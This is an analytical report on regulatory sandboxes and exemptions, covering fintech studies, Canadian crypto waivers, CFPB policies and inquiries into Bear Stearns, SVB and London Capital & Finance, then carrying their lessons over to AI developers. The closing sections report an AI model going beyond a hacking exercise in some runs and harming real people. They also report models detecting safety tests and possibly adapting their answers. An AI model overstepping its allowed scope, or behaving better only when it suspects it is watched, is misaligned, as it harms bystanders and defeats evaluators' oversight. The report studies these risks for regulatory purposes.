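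Hellmann and colleagues studied so few firms that they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Their main estimate is that entry lowered the chance of raising money in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so entry could have raised it by nearly 6. A 50% increase on 19.6% would be almost 10 points, however, so if Cornelli and colleagues' figure also refers to quarters, the small sample does not fully explain the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that part of it comes from method, since they only adjusted for firms' characteristics, while Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with those characteristics.

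Their sample also included only firms with data from both before and after entry. This excluded firms that closed soon after entering, so the sample can't be used to check Cornelli and colleagues' result on survival. Cornelli and colleagues had a much larger comparison group and more detail on investors, and the sandbox seems likely to have increased funding somewhat. The size of the increase is doubtful, and part of the apparent advantage of sandbox firms existed before the FCA admitted them.

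### Effects on the rest of the industry

Hellmann and colleagues also asked whether the sandbox helped firms that never entered it. For each industry, they counted how many firms joined the sandbox in a quarter, then looked at other startups in that industry in the four quarters before and after. More new companies appeared two and three quarters after a firm joined, and more companies raised money four quarters after. Perhaps startups saw a rival get through the FCA's process and decided that the rules were manageable.

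The evidence is weaker than the conclusion that "the FinTech industry is the real beneficiary" implies. The study tested nine timings for two outcomes, and by chance alone one or two of the 18 estimates would look significant at its loosest threshold. Three did, one of them at a strict threshold. The industry categories are a bigger problem. Of the matched sandbox firms, 44% belonged to two broad groups, computer programming and other computer services, which include thousands of companies with no connection to finance, such as video game studios. A savings app's entry into the sandbox is unlikely to have led to many more of these. The study controlled for trends common to all industries, but a boom limited to software could have increased both sandbox entrants and startups.

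The result is weak evidence against the concern that admission merely moves money from rejected firms to admitted ones. If that were the main effect, other firms in the same industries should have raised less, and they did not.

### Canadian crypto platforms

None of these British results include customers' losses. A firm that raised more money by selling people a bad product would count as a success. To measure harm, researchers would need the number of customers, complaints and losses at each firm during and after the test, preferably for rejected applicants as well.

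The best evidence about how sandboxes affect customers comes from Canada, where securities regulators used one to work out how to oversee online platforms for trading and storing crypto assets. The worst danger was that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' money, as happened at the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019, and at FTX in 2022. *Sandbox Fictions*, an article by Sarro, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found that the regulators reduced this danger but were slower to address other risks. They tended to act only when a risk resembled a familiar one from the ordinary securities business, or when customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction.

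This criticism is serious because the main argument for a sandbox is that a regulator watching a few firms closely will see trouble early. But the criticism is based on one country's experience with one volatile product, and customers can lose a great deal on crypto even if a platform keeps it safe.

According to Sarro, 19 platforms were still operating under individual waivers after they had officially left the sandbox. Some terms differed between platforms without public explanation. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually a dollar), although they had suggested in public that the terms did not allow it. Customers therefore could not be sure from a platform's waiver which rules regulators would enforce.

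The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions* lists decisions by firm. The crypto business of Wealthsimple, an online investment company, received decisions in August 2020, June 2021 and June 2023, and a sister company received another in December 2023. Outside crypto, AngelList, a platform for investing in startups, received its first decision in October 2016, and regulators amended it in 2018, 2019 and 2023. By comparison, most fintech sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years, according to Allen's work as cited in *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2025).

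Renewing a waiver was presumably easier than writing a general rule, much as extending the temporary mortgage category was easier than ending it. The individual terms still bind the platforms, which might otherwise have served Canadians from abroad under no rules. But new competitors must negotiate their own terms, and regulators learn little about whether the temporary terms would work for everyone. Sarro suggests that regulators decide when they must replace waivers with general rules and how they will monitor firms after the firms leave the sandbox.

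An opinion piece in Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, makes a related criticism of newer pilots by securities regulators in Ontario and across Canada, arguing that once a product is on the market, investors bear the risk of any issues the regulator has not yet settled.

### What sandboxes cost regulators

By November 2020, 57 jurisdictions had created or announced 73 sandboxes, according to Nabil's 2024 article. *How to Build a Regulatory Sandbox* (2022), a guide from CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people, reports from fieldwork that some early programs had no clear link to specific regulatory objectives.

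In 2019 a United Nations office for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported on regulators' experience with early sandboxes. According to Allen, they found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Innovation offices, where staff advise firms on how the rules apply to a new product, could often achieve similar results for less money. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would need.

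The finding on cost is convincing, since regulators have little reason to exaggerate their own bad planning. The finding on live tests depends more on judgment. A regulator can tell which of its questions could have been answered without a live test, but not which problems would have appeared only with real customers, and those are the problems a test is meant to find. The report therefore gives good reason to try advice first, but weaker reason never to test.

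Testing products across borders was even harder. In October 2020 the Global Financial Innovation Network, an association of regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Applicants had to meet the entry conditions of every country they chose. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two went on to live tests. The network has not run a second round. Two tests are too few to show whether the products were safe, but the drop from 38 applicants shows how much separate entry conditions can shrink a program.

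### American sandboxes with few users

In the United States, fintech sandboxes mostly failed to attract firms. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *State Lawmakers Need a Better Strategy* counts at least 11 states that had announced programs by January 2022. The institute, a free-market think tank, supports sandboxes, so it has no reason to understate their use. The late 2021 figures below come from the institute and Nabil's 2025 paper.

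| Program | Firms admitted |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | More than 200 |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | More than 100 |
| Utah, legal services | 31 in its first year |
| Hawaii, digital currency | 16 |
| Arizona, fintech | 11 |
| West Virginia, fintech | 1 |
| Wyoming (two programs) | 0 |
| Kentucky, Nevada and Utah, fintech and insurance | 0 |

The most likely reason is that the states had little to offer. Knight and Mitchell point out in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a regulator can only grant relief within its own authority. In Utah's financial sandbox, federal law, state criminal law and the state's general consumer protection law all still applied, according to the American Bankers Association's *State Legislation Governing Regulatory Sandboxes*. A lender that joined could avoid a few state rules but still had to follow federal rules and those of every other state where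 it had customers.

Utah's legal services sandbox is a useful contrast because it operated in the same state at about the same time. Nabil attributes its success to clear entry rules, broad eligibility and steady contact with the regulator. These may have helped, but the sandbox also offered more valuable relief. Non-lawyers generally may not own law firms or give legal advice, and the Utah Supreme Court, which ran the sandbox, could waive those limits. Sarro makes the same point about Canada, where crypto platforms sought entry only because broad prohibitions already covered them.

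Federal sandbox policy has reversed repeatedly. In September 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set up a Compliance Assistance Sandbox, which protected approved companies while they tested products, and a program of no-action letters. Few companies took part. Payactiv and Upstart, an online lender that uses AI to assess borrowers, both left in June 2022. PYMNTS's *Payactiv news and trends* puts them at more than 20% of the firms with special treatment, so there were fewer than ten in all. Payactiv had asked the Bureau to end its order, which covered only its existing products and would have needed changes before the company could alter its fees. Approval tied to a fixed product description suits companies that rarely change their products, which usually excludes startups.

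The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let its no-action letter and sandbox policies expire on September 30, 2022. ICBA, a trade group for small banks, had supported both policies. Its *CFPB Ending No-Action Letter, Sandbox Policies* (2022) reports that the Bureau concluded they did not advance innovation that benefits consumers and fell short on transparency and outside participation.

On January 10, 2025, days before the change of president, the Bureau revived its policies on no-action letters and compliance assistance sandbox approvals. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) lists the faults that the new versions were meant to correct: former officials had moved to private practice and back, single firms had dominated, and the old policies had no expiry date. According to Mondaq's *New Action on No-Action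 Letters*, the Bureau would refuse any company that was under investigation or had faced an enforcement action under federal consumer finance law in the past five years. This was tougher than the bad-actor disqualification in Rule 506, because a regulator would check the company's record before granting relief. A company would also lose its letter automatically if it materially changed its product, which would have made Payactiv's difficulty worse.

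The new policies lasted four months. On May 12, 2025, the Bureau withdrew them along with 65 other guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). The CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but neither policy appears to have returned. A third program, for testing new kinds of consumer disclosure, remained in place after the 2022 expiry and was not on the 2025 list.

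The Bureau had odd reasons for ending a relief program. It wanted to reduce the burden of guidance on companies, and it was also cutting back its enforcement. A promise not to enforce a rule is worth little when the agency has stopped enforcing most of its rules. Relief that depends on a policy statement is also fragile, because an agency can withdraw the statement without new legislation or even a request for comments. A company that needed three years to build a product could not have relied on either version of the policy.

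### The case for sandboxes and the case against

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes at length, gives four reasons to create AI sandboxes. Sandboxes bring products to market sooner, can respond to new technology faster than legislation can, let regulators find risks before a product spreads, and help regulators and firms learn from each other. Nabil considers learning the most important of these, and thinks a sandbox has failed if the regulator does not use the results to improve the rules for everyone.

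Allen replies that the evidence shows benefits to the firms admitted but almost nothing about the effects on anyone else. She argues that sandboxes remove protections in exchange for innovations that are often little more than a pleasant app. The regulator sees an unrepresentative group of firms and has a stake in their success. It could learn as much by talking to firms, without loosening any rules.

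Allen is right about the gap in the evidence. Hellmann and colleagues did look beyond the admitted firms, but an increase in startups doesn't show that products improved or that customers were safer. Her objection to removing protections is weaker for the FCA's sandbox, which removes few, since firms still need authorisation and remain liable to consumers. It is stronger for programs that attract firms mainly by suspending rules.

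The best evidence of benefits comes from a sandbox that offers much guidance and little relief from rules, so it does not show that suspending rules helps firms. Guidance seems to have produced much of the benefit, since firms whose chief executives knew financial law gained less, and the UN and Cambridge found that advice is often enough.

Ringe's claim about speed is only partly supported. Canadian regulators put terms on crypto platforms without waiting for new legislation, and those terms made customers' money safer. But years later the regulators had not replaced the terms with general rules, and Payactiv found its approval order too rigid to accommodate changes in its fees. The claim that regulators find risks early is the weakest, because the Canadian regulators often acted only after customers had been hurt.

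Hellmann and colleagues offer an example of learning that supports Allen more than it supports sandboxes. The first regulated British platform for buying startup shares agreed with the regulator that customers could qualify as investors by passing short online quizzes, and later platforms could expect similar treatment. Britain was already regulating such platforms before the sandbox opened, so a regulator can reach this kind of agreement through ordinary licensing.

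Allen's warning that regulators become "cheerleaders" for the firms they admit is plausible but largely untested. The tolerance of stablecoin trading in Canada fits this warning, but a regulator that was short of staff or still undecided about stablecoins might also have tolerated it. Researchers could test the idea by comparing how often a regulator penalizes former sandbox firms and similar firms that never took part for the same conduct. That would require regulators to publish the waivers, the complaints and the names of the firms together.

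## Official inquiries into exempted firms that collapsed

Regulators seldom publish how they dealt with an exempted firm, but if the firm collapses badly enough for a government to order an inquiry, investigators can read the supervisors' files. Such inquiries followed the collapses of the American investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, the British bond seller London Capital & Finance in 2019, and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. All three firms had operated under lighter rules than their size or advertising suggested.

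### Bear Stearns and the banks that used their own models

An American securities broker must hold a minimum amount of net capital so that it can repay customers and lenders if it has to close. Net capital is the broker's assets minus its liabilities, minus a "haircut" on each security it owns, which is a percentage of the security's value deducted in case its price falls before the broker can sell it. The SEC sets the percentages, but in April 2004 it voted to let the largest firms calculate haircuts with their own mathematical models instead. It expected this to reduce the deductions by about 40% on average.

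To get this relief, a broker's parent company had to accept SEC supervision of the whole group under what the SEC called the Consolidated Supervised Entities program. Five investment banks with no other group supervisor joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Citigroup and JPMorgan used the same capital method, but the Federal Reserve already supervised their groups. The investment banks had a second reason to join, because the European Union would have restricted their operations there unless an American regulator supervised the whole group.

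Each of the five had to report its capital ratio under the Basel standards, an international agreement among bank regulators, and warn the SEC if the ratio was likely to fall below 10%. Each also had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a year without unsecured loans. SEC staff later insisted that the 10% was a reporting threshold, not a legal minimum.

After Bear Stearns collapsed, a senator requested an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General. The resulting report, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that the SEC had approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before its inspectors had finished checking them. After Bear Stearns joined in November 2005, the SEC never inspected its group-wide risk management again.

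The staff still learned a good deal from regular meetings with the firm's risk managers. Before Bear Stearns joined, they knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded its own internal limits. They knew that its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its shareholders' money, was high. It reached about 33 to 1, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out the shareholders. They also knew that too few people checked its mortgage models, and that these people sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities and worked too closely with the traders. The Inspector General found no sign that staff tried to limit the mortgage holdings or the leverage. The audit's expert concluded that staff had acted as though they could not demand more capital while the firm's capital ratio was above 10%.

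Another SEC division reviewed the annual report that Bear Stearns filed in February 2007, but took more than seven months to ask about the firm's exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. The answer was due on October 12, but Bear Stearns got several extensions and replied on January 31, 2008. A second reviewer finished reading the reply on April 2, more than two weeks after the firm had collapsed.

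In the week of March 10, 2008, lenders stopped lending to Bear Stearns even against good collateral. By its own figures, the firm had met the program's capital standard throughout. Early that month it held $21 billion in liquid assets, more than four times the required $5 billion. The program's liquidity test had assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns's own 60-day test did not assume this, and from November 2006 the firm had worked to get lenders to commit to such loans in advance.

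JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns for $10 a share, down from $158 eleven months earlier, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent about $29 billion to support the sale. By the end of September, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC closed its Consolidated Supervised Entities program.

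SEC staff rejected most of the audit's reasoning, though they agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to them. They complained that the auditors had not interviewed Bear Stearns' managers and had treated informal staff notes as settled findings. They also argued that the program's standards were stricter than the international ones, but that the crisis was too severe for either.

The comparison is partly fair, since no regulator at the time planned for lenders to refuse good collateral. But it does not excuse the staff's failure to act on risks they had already identified. The audit does not claim that weak supervision caused the collapse.

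### The dispute over leverage

Press accounts in 2008 blamed the program for the banks' rising debt as well as for weak supervision. ProPublica's *SEC Oversight of Investment Banks Was in Shambles* describes a decision to exempt the banks from limits on debt, after which their debt "soared". As the claim spread, many people came to see the 2004 vote as a cause of the financial crisis.

In a review of 21 books on the financial crisis, Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, used the claim that the SEC removed leverage restrictions in 2004 as an example of a mistake that experts had repeated without checking. He quoted the SEC official who ran the program as saying that the agency "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004".

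In *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, Kwak (2012) replied that this is true only in a narrow sense. The SEC left the required amount of capital alone but changed how firms counted what they had. Suppose a broker has $10 billion and must deduct $4 billion in haircuts, leaving $6 billion. If using its own models cuts the haircuts by 40%, to $2.4 billion, it has $7.6 billion. It can move the extra $1.6 billion to another part of the group, where it would support $48 billion of assets at 30-to-1 leverage. So the rule made higher leverage possible, though Kwak conceded that nobody can tell how much it contributed.

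The firms' ratios of assets to shareholders' equity, which GAO compiled in 2009 for four of the five, help to narrow the question.

| Firm | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

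The four leverage ratios rose by an average of 2.7 points in the year before the program began operating in 2005, and by an average of 2.1 points over the next two years combined. If the new capital method had been driving leverage, the increase should have sped up after the firms joined, but it slowed. The ratios jumped in 2007, when mortgage losses were shrinking the banks' equity, which raises the ratio even if a bank borrows nothing more.

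Three of the four firms were also more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006. Kwak replies that a return to 1998 levels is hardly reassuring, because that year Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, nearly brought down other firms. That is a good reason to worry about the leverage, but it is not evidence that the program caused it.

SEC staff told GAO that the brokers had generally not used their smaller haircuts to take larger positions. Officials at one of the firms said it had not seen the program as a way to increase its leverage, and that market conditions and business opportunities had probably driven the later rise in leverage. Both had an interest in saying this, but the figures are consistent with their account, and the program probably added little to the banks' leverage. The more serious criticism is that the program gave the SEC a view of the whole group for the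 first time, and the SEC watched leverage rise without objecting.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the moving threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including yearly stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and left the Federal Reserve to decide how to treat banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Under its 2019 rules, most of these banks faced a stress test only every two years and could leave paper losses on bonds held for possible sale out of their capital. Most of this group was also exempt from the standard liquidity requirement.

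In 2015, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had urged the Senate to raise the $50 billion line, arguing that a bank like SVB posed no risk to the financial system. Its customers were mostly technology startups and their investors, who deposited large sums during the boom of 2020 and 2021. SVB's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $116 billion at the end of 2020 and $211 billion at the end of 2021.

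The rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets applied to SVB only after a delay. The Federal Reserve averaged a bank's assets over four quarters to decide whether it had crossed that threshold. A bank that reported $60 billion, $80 billion, $110 billion and $140 billion in successive quarters would average $97.5 billion, which is below the threshold even though the bank had been above it for half the year. Many of the duties began only some time after a bank's average crossed $100 billion. SVB's average did so in the first half of 2021, but its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024.

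SVB put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it intended to keep until they matured were worth $15 billion less than it had paid, almost as much as its equity.

When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. It had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to one breach by changing its model's assumptions, which lowered the reported risk without changing its bond holdings. Supervisors had rated its management of interest-rate risk satisfactory and were still preparing a formal criticism when the bank failed.

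In a review published seven weeks after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew and had done too little to make it fix the problems they did find.

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on March 10, when customers were ready to withdraw about $100 billion more. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit, but the government protected them all. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation initially estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, and charged other banks for the part that came from protecting uninsured deposits.

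### Would the old rules have saved it?

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented it but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, objects to blaming the 2018 law at all and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases.

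The critics are mostly right when each rule is considered separately. A stress test in 2022 would probably not have exposed the problem, because the Federal Reserve's scenario that year was a recession with falling interest rates, in which SVB's bonds would have gained value. Counting the paper losses on bonds held for possible sale would have lowered SVB's capital by about $1.9 billion, but left it well above the minimum. The much larger losses on the bonds SVB meant to keep did not count under the old rules either.

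The liquidity requirement would have mattered more. Federal Reserve staff estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short two months later, so it would have had to hold more cash or Treasury bonds. Even so, customers tried to withdraw about 85% of deposits in two days, and the requirement is designed for much smaller withdrawals over a month.

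The critics' explanation is also incomplete. Interest rates rose for every bank, and most banks in SVB's size band survived under the same relaxed rules, which counts against blaming the rules alone. SVB differed from them in its combination of rapid growth, uninsured customers who talked to one another, and a large bet on long-term bonds.

The case against the threshold change is that it delayed stricter supervision of SVB. Under the $50 billion threshold, the stricter regime would have applied from about 2018, before SVB's deposits tripled, and supervisors would have had several years to press for better controls while the bank was still fairly small. Nobody knows whether it would have grown differently. The review ends at March 8, the day before the run, so it cannot show how much extra cash would have calmed customers.

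The review also blames a change of attitude, in which supervisors became less assertive after 2018. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the bank regulation blog bankregblog, calls the conclusions on this point the most interesting in the review and also the most nebulous. They also deserve some caution because Michael Barr, who led the review, had little to lose by criticizing the 2019 changes. KQED notes that Randal Quarles, his predecessor as head of supervision, oversaw them. However, Barr took over in July 2022, and the review is also hard on supervisors for the months when he was in charge.

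### London Capital & Finance and the regulator's name

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold "mini-bonds", loans to the company that investors could not resell. It said it would lend the money to small and medium-sized businesses. According to *Consequences of Report Published into the FCA's Mishandling* (2021), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 11,625 ordinary investors held bonds worth more than £237 million, which offered interest of up to 8% a year.

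LCF could issue its own bonds without authorisation or special relief, because British law does not treat this as a regulated activity. However, an authorised firm must approve advertisements for such bonds. In 2016 the FCA authorised LCF for other activities that made up little of its business, such as advising companies on finance. This allowed LCF to approve its own advertisements and truthfully tell savers that the FCA had authorised it.

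The remaining conditions were that LCF's advertising be fair, clear and not misleading, and that the firm as a whole be fit for authorisation. The FCA had several warnings that LCF was failing to meet them. A financial adviser wrote to the agency with detailed concerns in 2015, members of the public phoned to report suspected fraud, and FCA staff told LCF several times to correct misleading advertisements. Staff handled each advertisement separately and did not ask what the repeated breaches implied about the firm. Some call handlers reassured callers that LCF was legitimate without explaining that its bond business was largely unregulated.

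In December 2018 the FCA ordered LCF to withdraw its advertising immediately, and the company entered administration, a form of insolvency, on January 30, 2019 (FCA). In 2024 a High Court judge found that LCF had been run as a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones.

In November 2020, Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal court judge, delivered her independent report on the FCA's conduct. FX News Group's *FCA under fire for failures of LCF regulation* reports her conclusions that the FCA had not supervised LCF in a way that met its own legal objectives, and that the bondholders were entitled to more protection. She was more cautious about whether better supervision would have reduced the losses. Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report* quotes her view that it was "at the least, possible" that the FCA could have stopped LCF from raising as much as it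 did. Bond Review, a website that tracks such investments, goes further and assigns the FCA a large part of the blame for the losses.

Buyers could know little about their protection, because two people with the same bond could receive different amounts from different bodies under a legal distinction they had never heard of. Britain's compensation fund covers regulated activities, so it could pay only some of the bondholders, depending on how they had come to buy. It paid about 2,900 people some £58 million. The government then set up a one-time scheme for most of the rest, which paid 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000 each, and cost taxpayers about £115 million. Together the two returned roughly 73% of the £237 million.

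Financial Institutions News' *Final reports on FCA supervision of LCF and Connaught make damning reading* (2020) lists nine recommendations to the FCA and four to the Treasury, the finance ministry, which accepted them all. The FCA had already banned companies from marketing speculative mini-bonds to the general public in January 2020, and it made the ban permanent a year later. Since February 2024 an authorised firm has needed specific permission to approve advertisements for unauthorised companies. That rule addresses a related problem, but it would not have stopped LCF from approving its own advertisements.

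Britain has made less progress with its exemption for wealthy investors, which lets people who certify their own wealth receive advertisements that no authorised firm has approved. In January 2024 the government raised the qualifying income from £100,000 to £170,000 and the qualifying net assets from £250,000 to £430,000. The old thresholds had stood for about two decades, and inflation had brought many more people within the exemption. Startups and their backers complained that the change would exclude too many investors, particularly women and people outside London, and within two months the government restored the old thresholds. The complaint was plausible, but the reversal also shows how hard it is to narrow an exemption once companies raise money through it.

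### Voluntary entry, fast growth and borrowed credibility

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman in 2008, concluded from the collapse of Bear Stearns that "voluntary regulation does not work." He argued that because a bank could leave the program at will, it had less reason to obey, and staff had less confidence in giving it orders. This concern applies to any scheme that firms can freely join or leave, including opt-in verification for AI developers.

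Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. Voluntary membership may have made the SEC more timid, but the banks' threat to leave was weaker than it looked, because the European rules gave them a strong reason to stay under some group supervisor. Supervisors with full powers were also timid. Supervision of SVB was compulsory, yet its supervisors found problems and failed to make the bank fix them. The FCA could have acted against LCF at any time after it authorised the firm.

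The SVB problem is easier to fix. Some banks stay just below a size threshold to avoid a rule, but SVB grew past the threshold and the rule took years to apply to it. Averaging a bank's size over four quarters means a brief spike in deposits doesn't force it to change its systems, but the average is a poor measure for a bank that triples in size in two years. Regulators could keep the average for slow-growing banks and apply the rule at once to any bank that doubles in size within a year, since rapid growth is itself a sign of risk.

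Professional lenders did not rely on the SEC's assurance that Bear Stearns was well capitalized. By early March 2008, investors demanded 4.6 percentage points more interest on one of its bonds than on Treasury bonds, although its official capital ratio was still above the standard. LCF's savers had no such information and relied on the firm's FCA authorisation. Partial authorisation is therefore most dangerous when a firm sells to the public, who will reasonably assume that the regulator has checked the product.

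In each case, regulators also seem to have asked fewer questions because the firm had met a condition. SEC staff did not ask for more capital, because the ratio was above 10%. SVB's supervisors waited for tests to take effect on a set timetable, although the bank had already outgrown them. FCA staff closed the file once LCF had corrected an advertisement.

### Why collapses are a poor sample

Governments order inquiries into exempted firms that collapse, but not into those that do well. The reports therefore cannot show how often exemptions end badly, or whether the faults they describe are unusual among exempted firms.

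Suppose a regulator exempts 100 banks, 60 of them ignore a warning from their supervisors, and the only three that fail are among those 60. The inquiry into each failure will find an ignored warning, which will look like a cause even though 57 of the 60 banks that ignored warnings (95%) survived. Even if ignoring a warning were unrelated to failure, all three failed banks would come from that group about one time in five.

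Bear Stearns' leverage of 33 to 1 looks reckless in the Inspector General's account, but Morgan Stanley's was 33.4 to 1 at the end of 2007, and it survived as an independent company, though with government help. JPMorgan calculated its broker's capital by the same relaxed method as Bear Stearns and was strong enough to buy it. This suggests that a bank's other features, such as insured deposits and access to Federal Reserve loans, mattered more than the capital method. The SVB review handles comparison with other firms better than the other inquiries because it compares the bank's 31 open findings with those of its peers.

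Inquiries also rely on records, so they are better at finding failures of supervision than at finding the effects of having no supervision. The SEC Office of Inspector General's companion audit in 2008 examined a program that required 146 brokers to send the SEC information about risks at other companies in their groups. Nearly a third of the brokers had not filed, and staff reviewed only six in depth. If one of the other 140 had collapsed, investigators would have found few missed warnings, because SEC staff had barely looked for any.

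Limited briefs and the investigators' own interests also shape these reports. Gloster was asked to examine the FCA, not LCF's managers, so her report focuses more on the regulator's mistakes than on the fraud. The SEC's staff and its Inspector General were partly arguing over who would take the blame.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. Bear Stearns satisfied the program's capital and liquidity conditions until the week it collapsed, so satisfying them did not make a firm safe. Case reports can also show how a failure developed, including details that a count of bankruptcies would miss, such as SVB's decision to change its model when it produced an unwelcome result. To learn whether surviving firms do the same, a regulator would have to pick some at random and read their files as closely as investigators read a failed firm's.

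## How far results from finance carry over to AI developers

The main harm that firms in the financial studies could do was to lose or steal other people's money. AI developers can cause many kinds of harm, often to people who never dealt with them. Some of the financial results are therefore too optimistic as a guide to AI, and a few are too pessimistic.

Most of the evidence from finance applies directly to a lender that uses a model to score applicants, because it is still a lender. The evidence is harder to apply to a company that trains general-purpose models, which other people then use for almost anything.

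### Who bears the loss

Suppose an accredited investor puts $50,000 into an exempt offering that turns out to be a fraud. She chose to invest, she can't lose more than $50,000, and she could have demanded a lower price because the company told her so little. Buyers of shares in emerging growth companies seem to have demanded lower prices for that reason.

A bystander harmed by an AI system did not choose the risk or receive a discount for bearing it, and the possible loss has no fixed limit. Nobody can screen bystanders the way issuers screen buyers under Regulation D.

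A developer can't pay more in damages than it owns, which limits its own loss. Illinois's SB 3444 treats $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe. A safety measure that costs $3 million and cuts the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth $10 million to society, but only $1 million to a developer with $100 million in assets. That developer would have a financial reason to skip the measure even if the courts worked perfectly. Kaplow made this point about small firms, but AI damage could be large enough for it to apply to big ones.

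This difference makes results from private offerings too optimistic a guide to AI. Bank failures are a better guide, since other banks paid part of the cost of rescuing Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. A firm that doesn't pay for the harm it does will take too many risks. Woodall argues that the House bill on AI in finance would likewise let firms keep the benefits of AI and leave the public with the risks, though this is overstated because customers may also gain from cheaper or faster services.

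### Few developers, many runs

Companies began more than 73,000 exempt offerings in two years, while only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. If five developers work under an exemption for ten years, and it doubles each one's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 2%, the chance of a decade without any accident falls only from 61% to 36%. Ten years with no accident, or with one, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the exemption was safe.

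Difference-in-differences would not help much either. A law that exempted three of the five developers would leave only two for comparison, and these would probably differ from the others in size, products and customers. Comparing the thousands of businesses that build on the same few models wouldn't solve the problem, because a flaw in one model can affect every business that uses it at once.

Researchers can restart an AI model from the same point dozens of times and record what it does, which nobody can do with a hedge fund. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs (21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%) and affected real people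 and organizations. That is a more useful estimate than anyone has for fraud in private offerings.

AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so this is not an estimate for the products Anthropic sells.

### What a supervised trial can show

Regulators testing an AI model, unlike those testing a savings app, now have to worry that it will recognize the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that in tests AISI reported in December, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*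 (2026) notes that such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 task out of 100 when it takes the situation to be real and in 1 out of 1,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trial runs, it will misbehave in about 1 trial run out of 700. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave about seven times as often there as in the trial.

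A model can suspect a test without acting differently because of it. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, says AISI's report found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether someone is monitoring them. But when the institute replayed the hacking exercise in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less and also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better, detected tests better, or both.

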